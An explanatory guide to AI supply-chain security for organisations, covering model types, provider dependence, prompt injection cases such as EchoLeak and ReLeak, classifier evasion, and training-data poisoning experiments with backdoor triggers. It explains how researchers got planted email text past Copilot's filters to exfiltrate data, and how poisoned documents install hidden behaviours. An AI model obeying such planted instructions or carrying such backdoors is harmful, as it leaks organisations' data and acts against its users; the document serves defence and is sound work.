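# AI security for organisations: model types, dependence on providers, and supply chain risk

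## What an organisation relies on when it uses AI

For an organisation that uses artificial intelligence (AI) without building it, AI security means protecting systems and data when other companies own or run some of the parts. Most organisations are in this position. Developing a leading general-purpose AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. A hospital or shop that wants a program to summarise letters or answer customers therefore buys access to an AI system or downloads one. Either way, it depends on an AI supply chain, which is the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services behind an AI system.

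### How a model comes to exist, and what happens when someone uses it

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, such as free delivery on orders over fifty pounds. Developers build a model as a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and give each connection between units a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. At first the weights produce nonsense, and training adjusts them until the output becomes useful.

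Developers begin by gathering an immense number of examples from across the internet as training data, then remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. The next step is pre-training, in which a model that writes text typically learns to predict the next word. The training software feeds in a passage, compares the network's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. It does this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

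Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical product or answers that people have rated as good or bad. The company that fine-tunes a model may not be the one that pre-trained it. For example, an insurer can fine-tune someone else's model on its own claims letters. One model may therefore have several makers, and several companies may have stored its files.

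A model's finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with the files and suitable machines can run the model. If the developer keeps the files private, the model is closed, and customers can use it only through a service run by the developer or a cloud company. If the developer lets anyone download the files under a licence, the model is open-weight. Open-weight is less than open source because most of these developers keep the training data and training code private, so an organisation can have all of a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on.

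Using a trained model is called inference. The system breaks the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns them into numbers and passes the numbers through the model's layers. The result is a probability for each token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the output is complete. The weights do not change during this process, so the model does not learn from a conversation as it happens, though a provider (a company that runs a model or an AI service for others) can keep the text and train a later model on it.

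People also rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and connections to other applications. An organisation may choose its model carefully and still know little about the rest of the system.

### Four arrangements

An organisation can have the least involvement with a model when AI comes inside software that it bought for another purpose. For example, a helpdesk program might add a button that summarises complaints. The vendor chose the model, and the program may well send each complaint over the internet to a provider the customer has never heard of. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, warns that such bundled services leave adopters with little or no view of how the models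 were developed, what data they rely on and who maintains them. A small number of models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, so an organisation with three software vendors may find that all three depend on one provider.

When an organisation uses a closed model through an API, its own developers write the application. The API is the interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's model and receive answers. Each request carries a key, a kind of credential, so a thief who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples, but customers do not receive the resulting weights.

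A cloud company can also host an open-weight model and rent out access to it. The customer's software uses it in almost the same way as a closed API, sending requests to machines that someone else owns and receiving answers. Unlike with a closed model, the customer could get the same weights elsewhere.

An organisation can instead download a model's weights and run them on its own machines. Its data can then stay on its premises, and it doesn't depend on a provider for the model itself, but it also has no provider to call when the model breaks.

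The table sets out who has practical control in each case.

| Who controls… | AI built into bought software | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model hosted by a cloud company | Open-weight model on the organisation's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the weights | The vendor, or a provider behind it | The provider | Anyone may hold a copy; the cloud company runs the one in use | The organisation, for its own copy |
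| the data sent in | The vendor, then any provider behind it | The customer until it sends the data, then the provider | The customer until it sends the data, then the cloud company | The organisation |
| updates | The vendor, and any provider behind it | The provider | The cloud company; the model's developer cannot reach the copy | The organisation; no fix arrives unless staff install it |
| logs | The vendor; the customer sees what the product shows | The provider for its own; the customer can record its own requests and answers | The cloud company for its own; the customer can record its own requests and answers | The organisation |
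| shutdown | The vendor, or a provider behind it | The provider | The cloud company, for its service; the customer can move to another copy | The organisation |

These entries follow from who runs the machines, though a contract can reduce their effect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the country's national cyber security agency, suggests terms that stop a vendor using customer data for training, give the customer a right to audit and oblige the vendor to plan for continuity of service. Such terms restrict what a vendor may do with data on its servers, but they do not bind an intruder who gains access to those servers.

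An organisation that gets the control in the last column by running its own copy of a model also takes on the provider's maintenance work, including finding out when something needs fixing. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one or make anyone replace it.

Mixed arrangements are common, so the four columns are best applied to each use of AI separately. One company may run an open-weight model on its own machines for contracts, pay for a closed model to help its programmers, and use email software that contains a third model nobody in the company chose.

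### The six parts of the AI supply chain

Official guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies of seven other countries divides the supply chain into six parts. For a shop with an AI support assistant they might look like this:

- Data: the returns policy from which the assistant takes its answers. The text that the developer used to train the model belongs here too.
- Models: the language model that writes the replies.
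- Software: the code library that the shop's programmers installed to send requests to that model.
- Infrastructure: the rented cloud servers on which the assistant runs.
- Hardware: the graphics processors that carry out the calculations, with the drivers and firmware that operate them.
- Third-party services: an outside company that stores the shop's documents and searches them on request.

The boundaries between the six parts are a matter of convenience. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, sorts much the same material into data, model, application and infrastructure. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre use five layers, from chips to the user's screen. The six-part version has an advantage for buyers because it lists services run by other companies separately. Those services are easy to overlook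 because nobody in the organisation installed anything.

A sound model does not protect an organisation if another part of its AI system is unsafe. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed the package got malware that mined cryptocurrency on their machines. Much of the software in an AI system arrives as dependencies, meaning other software that a program needs to run. Installation tools often fetch these automatically, so organisations tend to have more software installed than they chose.

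### One customer question, from end to end

Suppose a furniture shop's chat assistant uses a closed model through an API. A customer types, "My sofa came with a torn cushion. Can I have a refund?" She sees only the shop and its chat window.

A customer-service software company makes the chat window, and her message goes first to that company's servers. An input filter then checks the message for abuse and attempts to manipulate the assistant, and blanks out personal details such as her telephone number. This shop's filter comes from a specialist supplier and may well be a model itself.

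The question then goes to another provider's embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The shop has already put its policies and product manuals through the same model and stored the results in a vector database, which searches by closeness of meaning. Well-known vector databases include Pinecone, Milvus and Weaviate. The database company's servers find the passages closest in meaning to the question, including the one on damaged goods. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data.

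The assistant's software also fetches the customer's order from the shop's records, using a credential for the order system. It then combines the shop's standing instructions, the retrieved passages, the order and the question into a single input. All of it reaches the model as text, so a sentence that someone has planted in one of those documents may work as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection.

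The input now passes through a gateway, which is software that sits between an organisation's applications and its AI providers, routes requests and holds the API keys. The shop runs the gateway but did not write it. The gateway attaches the key and sends the request to the model's provider, whose servers check the key and run the model on a chipmaker's processors in a cloud company's data centre. The answer is yes, within thirty days and with a photograph of the damage. It returns through the gateway to an output filter from the same specialist supplier, and then to the chat window.

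Counting the shop, that makes nine companies. The others are the chat software company, the filter supplier, the embedding provider, the database company, the gateway's maker, the model's provider, the cloud company and the chipmaker. The number would be much larger if it included the volunteers and firms who maintain the underlying libraries. At least three outside companies received the customer's question as readable text, and any of them may have logged it. The chat software company also received her telephone number, as did the filter supplier, whose job was to remove it.

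Each of these parts can also fail in its own way. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an attacker in control of a filter could switch it off for chosen users or questions while the monitoring showed nothing wrong. A tampered embedding model could retrieve the wrong documents for particular questions. A vector database that serves many customers from shared machines could leak one customer's documents to another. These faults would all be outside the language model, the part people usually have in mind when they ask whether an AI system is safe.

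If the shop ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would no longer depend on the model's provider, or on the embedding provider if it also ran the embedding model itself. It would still depend on the chat company, the filter supplier, the database company and the gateway's author, and it would need a supplier for its processors.

If the assistant could issue the refund as well as promise it, it would be an agent, meaning a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. The same companies would be involved, but a fault in any part they supply could cause money to be paid out wrongly.

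### Where a model differs from ordinary software

Much of this chain is ordinary software, and the usual precautions apply to it. The model differs from ordinary software in two ways that matter when checking it.

The first is that nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights. Buyers of ordinary closed software cannot read its code either, but its maker can, and can find the line that caused a fault. A model's maker often cannot do this, because what the model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers are often unable to trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Techniques for looking inside models rely on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead. Computer scientists also cannot yet give firm numerical assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A checksum,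 a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that a downloaded model is the same file the developer published, but not how the model will respond to an unusual question. The only way to find that out is to test the model on a sample of the questions people might ask.

The second difference is that the same input may give different outputs, which complicates testing. The variation is partly deliberate, because a system usually picks each token with some randomness, weighted by the probabilities. But it persists when the randomness is off. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines measured it for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind that works with text). They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight model from the Qwen family, with the system set to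 always pick the most likely token. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

In one test, a model answered the same prompt about a physicist 1,000 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts differed from there. This happened because computers round numbers when they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An inference server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. A customer's answer can therefore change because other people are using the service, even though none of their data leaks into it.

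Running the model on one's own machines does not by itself fix this problem. Thinking Machines fixed it by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, after which all 1,000 answers matched. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions of the fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter a model's responses. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a tiny difference early on can change the later steps.

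The birthplace example is harmless, and most such differences probably are, but the variation makes a model's outputs harder for a security team to interpret. An unexpected change in output for the same input is a reason to suspect tampering with most ordinary programs, whereas with a model it may mean only that the server was busier than yesterday. One good answer in a test is also weak evidence, so any important check needs many runs, and someone has to decide beforehand how many bad answers are too many.

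### Three questions

Competence here can simply mean that the staff of an organisation that buys, connects or hosts AI are able to answer three questions about each AI system in use: what kind of model is it, who can change it or take it away, and what is it made of? They do not need to be able to train a model to answer these questions.

The furniture shop could answer the first question in a sentence, by saying that it uses a closed model through an API, a second model for search and perhaps a third in the filter. To answer the second, it would need to put a name in each row of the table, then do the same for the embedding model. The numbers in the vector database can only be used with the embedding model that produced them, so if the provider withdrew that model, the shop would have to process all its documents again with another.

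Organisations seem least able to answer the third question. Before a workshop on AI supply chains, Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre surveyed 18 participants from 13 organisations in fields such as finance, transport and defence. Of these, 78% said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems. The sample is far too small to represent organisations in general, and people who agree to attend such a workshop probably know more about their AI supply chains than most.

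## How the type of model changes the risk

The kind of model an organisation uses largely determines how the system can go wrong and what an attacker can gain from it. Incoming email is useful for comparing the kinds, because strangers write much of it and AI can handle it in several ways. A classifier can sort the mail, a language model can draft replies for staff to send, or an agent can search the mailbox and send messages itself.

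*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on AI by the type of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as the mail classifier does. Generative AI, which includes the drafting model and the agent, produces new content such as text. The main attacks on predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative systems they are poisoning, direct prompting by the user and indirect prompt injection by a third party. Poisoning usually happens before an organisation starts using a model, whereas evasion and indirect prompt injection can arrive in the mail.

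The taxonomy also sorts attacks by goal. An attacker may want to stop a system working, make it produce wrong results or extract private information. With generative AI, an attacker may also want to get round the developer's restrictions on harmful output.

| | Classifier that sorts mail | Language model that drafts replies | Agent that searches and sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the output arises | The model gives each mail a score, and a cut-off decides where it goes | The model writes a reply token by token | The model's outputs trigger actions, and the results feed its next output |
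| Failure without an attacker | Good mail blocked, bad mail delivered | A fluent draft with a wrong fact in it | A real message to the wrong person |
| What an attacker can do | Disguise a mail so that it passes | Plant text that changes the draft | Plant text that changes the actions |
| A test that would show it | Labelled mail, some of it disguised | Repeated drafts, some from mail with planted text | A trial mailbox with invented secrets and a record of every action |

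### A classifier that sorts mail

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers train an email filter, for example, on messages that people have labelled as harmless or malicious. The model uses features such as the sender, links and wording to give each new message a score, and the software blocks the message if the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more malicious mail but also blocks more harmless mail.

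Suppose 10,000 emails arrive in a day and 50 of them are malicious. The classifier detects 99% of the malicious emails and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 49.5 malicious emails and 99.5 of the 9,950 harmless ones. A supplier could truthfully call this product 99% accurate, but staff who checked the quarantine folder would find about two harmless emails for every malicious one.

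This happens because harmless mail outnumbers malicious mail by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless mail produces many false alarms. If only five of the 10,000 messages were malicious, the same classifier would raise about 105 flags, and about five would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% in the original example would leave about 59 flags, five in six of them correct. A buyer therefore learns more from the false alarm rate on its own mail than from a headline detection rate.

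An attacker can alter a malicious email until it passes the classifier, which is called evasion. Researchers showed in 2004 that this worked against spam filters. The attacker often doesn't need to see inside the model and can try variations and note which ones pass. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found that attackers had doctored 100 of them, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring images.

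The 99% in the example therefore holds only for mail that resembles the test mail. If attackers disguised their messages well enough to cut detection to 60%, 20 of the 50 would get through, and the number of false alarms would stay the same. A proper test uses labelled mail that was not in the training data, plus malicious messages that testers have disguised. Developers can also train the classifier on disguised examples with the correct labels. This is one of the better defences, but it is expensive and usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary mail.

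An outsider who evades this classifier only gets a message into the wrong folder. A person or another program still has to act on the message before it causes any harm.

### A language model that drafts replies

A drafting model builds its reply from everything in its input and can produce any text, whereas the classifier can only choose a category. Counting errors in a draft also takes more work, because there is no single right reply to compare it with.

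Even with no attacker involved, the model may promise a refund that the company doesn't offer or overlook half of a complaint, and the draft will read as smoothly as a correct one. The software that decides what goes into the input can also fail. Knutsson reported in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that a coding error affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. From 21 January 2026, its chat feature summarised emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders even when they carried confidentiality labels and the organisation had set rules to keep them out. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. It began rolling out a fix in early February and did not disclose how many organisations were affected.

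An attacker gets in through prompt injection, which is indirect when the planted text arrives in something the model reads, such as an email, rather than from the person using the model. The model's draft might then contain a false account number or a link to a fake login page, or omit a warning that the employee needed to see. If the input also held another customer's details, the draft might include them in a reply addressed to the attacker. An employee who reads the draft carefully can stop all of this, so the attacker can affect only the text on the screen, provided the software does nothing but display it.

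Staff can test the design by running a sample of real emails through the system several times each, since the output varies, and marking the factual errors. They can then plant a harmless instruction in the emails, such as one to include an unusual word in the reply, run them again, and count how often the word appears.

### An agent that searches the mailbox and sends

An agent runs a language model in a loop. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. The model outputs the name of a tool and the input for it, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is finished, so a sentence from one email can influence every later step.

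Small errors add up in such a loop. If each step goes right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a task of ten steps goes right only about 90% of the time. The errors also take effect immediately. For example, a message to the wrong Mr Khan has already gone out by the time somebody notices the mistake.

Planted text does more damage in an agent because the attacker can use whatever tools the agent has. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an injected instruction could make an email assistant forward mail to an attacker's inbox, or send similar malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list so that the attack spreads like a worm.

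An agent's final answer is a poor test of whether an attack succeeded, because the agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Testers need a trial mailbox with fake secrets, planted instructions and a record of every search and message. AgentDojo, a published framework for testing agents, similarly places malicious instructions in the data that the agent's tools return.

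### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal an organisation's data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The Copilot they studied fell between the drafting model and the agent, because it could search a lot of material but could not send email.

The first part of the explanation is how widely Copilot could search. It could read the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files, Office documents, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history, according to the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). When the employee asked a question, Copilot retrieved whatever seemed relevant and put it into one input. If an email from outside seemed relevant, its text went to the model alongside the company's internal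 documents. The researchers called the flaw "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question, but its users do that routinely.

Anything in the model's input at that moment could leak, including the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The planted text told the model to pick out the most sensitive items. Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained that data. When the application automatically fetched the image, it sent the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

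Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites. The researchers evaded the classifier with an email that read like ordinary business correspondence meant for its human recipient. They also found a form of link that the filter missed and a Microsoft service on the approved list that would pass the request on. Copilot could omit the email from the sources it cited, so the employee would have had no obvious sign of the theft.

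Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Its entry in a public database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives no affected version number. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content and reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some settings. Such restrictions also make the assistant less useful, since some of the emails it ignores would have helped.

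Microsoft and the researchers said they knew of no customer who had lost data. But customers were exposed for about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw, and Ravia believes that no setting available to their administrators would have protected them. Because Microsoft controlled the hosted service, it could repair the flaw for customers for free, but until it did, they could protect themselves only by not using the product.

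The claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind needs some qualification, because the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks rely on what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out. Organisations can quickly check for these three conditions before connecting an AI system to their mail. Copilot met the third because of how an application displayed pictures, which a buyer might easily not recognise as a way to send data out.

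### Why there is no firm boundary

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. On a badly written site, an attacker could type SQL into a field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers can now reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command.

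David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure is available. A database treats commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, and the operator's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email all feed that prediction in the same way. Developers can mark which part is which, but the markings are more tokens in the same input, so they make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction but can't prevent it entirely.

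David C's example is a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it, which may work because the model has no separate channel for the recruiter's instructions. He prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", a term for a privileged program that a less privileged user can induce to act for them. Ordinary programs of this kind can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

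Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, call the weakness similar to the one behind SQL injection. They are comparing the causes of the two weaknesses, whereas David C is comparing the remedies. They agree with him that the problem arises because instructions and data share a channel, and that current defences do not give full protection. The difference in remedies matters more to a buyer, because a supplier who claims to have "stopped" prompt injection is promising something that current technology does not allow.

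### How well the defences hold

Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over any instructions in a document. The best recent evidence of how well this works comes from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026). Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model evidently makes a large difference, whether because of training or something else. More capable models were not reliably more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was highly capable but the easiest to attack.

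These rates come from determined attempts against models from 2025, so they don't give the chance that an ordinary hostile email will work today. Even the lowest rate can add up to a high risk, because an attacker can send many emails. If each email had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 200 emails would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Filters have a weaker record. A filter that blocks known phrases is easy to avoid because an instruction can be worded in endless ways, and a classifier used as a filter can also be evaded. In December 2026 members of the EchoLeak team, by then at the security company Cato Networks, published three new ways of getting data out of Copilot by email, which they called ReLeak. They had used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, so filters now have to withstand automated trial and error as well as prompts written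 by people. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed a version worded as a routine business requirement. Microsoft's injection classifier had again failed to stop the attack.

Each ReLeak method took data out by a different route, through an image, a document that Copilot itself created, or the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft fixed all three between September and November 2026, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, describes a separate flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Each route needs to be fixed when it is found, but the pattern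 since EchoLeak suggests that there will be others.

Human approval works only if the software stops before the action and shows the person what is about to happen. Copilot showed no such request in the ReLeak attacks. In EchoLeak, the data leaked as the answer appeared on the screen, so requiring a person to approve every outgoing email would not have stopped it. People may also stop checking requests carefully when they see too many, as with the classifier's alarms. An employee who confirms 150 harmless actions a day will probably confirm a harmful one too, so it makes sense to require approval only for a few serious actions, such as writing to a new address or attaching a file.

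Limiting what the system can reach is the most dependable defence because it does not rely on the model behaving well. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger has no right to search the company's mailbox, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to search it either. David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal it early.

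For the mail agent, the rule means splitting up the work. One model, which has no tools, reads the stranger's message. Ordinary code accepts only a category from a fixed list and an order number in the right format from that model, and checks that the order belongs to the sender. A second model, which never sees the original message, drafts a reply from the order record, and the code sends it only to the address on that record. A planted instruction could still put a mail in the wrong category, which is roughly the harm that evasion does to a classifier, but it could not be used to access the mailbox.

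However, this agent cannot handle a request such as "please resend the contract we discussed in March", which may be the kind of task the organisation wanted an agent for. David C advises that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A company might reasonably accept that risk for a sales inbox but refuse it for its legal department's mailbox.

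## Poisoned training data and the 250-document experiment

Poisoning is deliberate tampering with a model's training data or weights. Its effect stays in the model, whereas prompt injection affects a model only while the planted text is in its input. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an unusual word, is present. A model with a backdoor answers ordinary questions normally, so an organisation could use it for months without noticing.

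Pre-training data is an obvious target because developers collect much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

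### What the researchers did

The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights). They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

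According to Anthropic, the team began each document with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then added the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. An attacker could then put the trigger on a web page to make the model useless whenever it processed that page.

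To measure whether the attack worked, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of unpredictability that is low for normal sentences and high for random words. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, while text without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model.

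The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in 620,000. The table compares this with the 0.1% that the attacker controlled in an earlier poisoning experiment.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
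|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If attackers need a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a percentage of the training data, a larger dataset doesn't make their work harder, and it draws on more web pages where they could plant something. Anthropic adds that the attackers' main difficulty was probably always getting their pages into a developer's dataset, not producing enough of them. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

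### How far the result reaches

The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch to German. A model of 13 billion parameters is also small by 2026 standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data.

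Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour and included the training that follows pre-training. They pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and the hidden behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent, which had 0.6 billion parameters.

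That 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 250, the attack failed on all five models, though they trained each only once. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent with a different trigger gave the malicious command for 1.4% of requests. So 250 documents seem to be enough for a simple behaviour such as producing gibberish, but a harmful action probably takes many more, at least in small models.

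Getting the documents into a dataset is also harder than publishing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that text posted in website comment sections ends up in training data. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Software that posts comments automatically could do this. The estimate relies on one published set of filters, and large developers may use stricter ones.

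Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning cut this to 2.6 points, and smaller models kept more of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models kept the backdoor better. The results may differ because the planted behaviours differ. Ordinary fine-tuning examples may well correct a general preference, but they are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they probably don't correct a behaviour that appears only with it. Neither team trained a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones, so it is still unclear how well poisoning survives fine-tuning in those.

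### Whether organisations have already been victims

The Australian Cyber Security Centre says in its guidance that research from 2025 found several organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning, but it doesn't name them. The research is probably a survey published a month before the guidance by IO, which sells a platform for managing security and compliance. Of the 3,001 security managers surveyed in the UK and the US, 26% said data poisoning had hit their organisation in the past year. The polling company Censuswide ran the survey for IO, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025).

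The sample is large, but the survey's main weakness is that we don't know what the 780 or so managers who answered yes had seen. IO describes poisoning as hackers corrupting training data to plant backdoors, sabotage performance or manipulate results, but the survey recorded what managers believed and did not examine their models. Some may have meant spam in a dataset or a planted document in a search index. IO also sells products to worried managers, which is another reason to treat the headline figure with caution.

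The true rate could also be higher, since a good backdoor is hard to notice. In a poll described in *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 35% of European organisations could not say whether an AI-powered attack had hit them. The IO survey is reasonable evidence that some managers have met something they call poisoning, but weak evidence that a quarter of organisations had a poisoned model, so the guidance is wise to say only "several".

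The Centre also says joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. A statement backed by government agencies deserves more weight than a vendor's poll, but the guidance does not describe a case, so readers cannot learn how the attackers got in or what they changed.

### Poison in a model that someone else trained

Customers of a closed model cannot inspect it, but they can ask the provider where the training data came from, how the provider filtered it and whether anyone looked for backdoors. They can also run their own test questions before adopting the model and whenever the provider changes it.

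An organisation that downloads an open-weight model can check more. It can get the file from the developer's own page and compare its checksum, or hash, with the one the developer published. It can also keep a register of the versions its staff have tested and approved. Comparing hashes does not detect poisoned training data, because the poisoned model is the developer's genuine file and its hash will match.

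Ordinary tests also miss the poisoning because they do not contain the trigger. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Guessing the trigger is usually impractical because there are about 309 million possible strings of six capital letters, and a trigger can be longer or can be an ordinary phrase.

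Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor in open-weight models. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The result is useful, but the scanner missed five poisoned models, and customers of a closed model cannot run it because it needs the weights.

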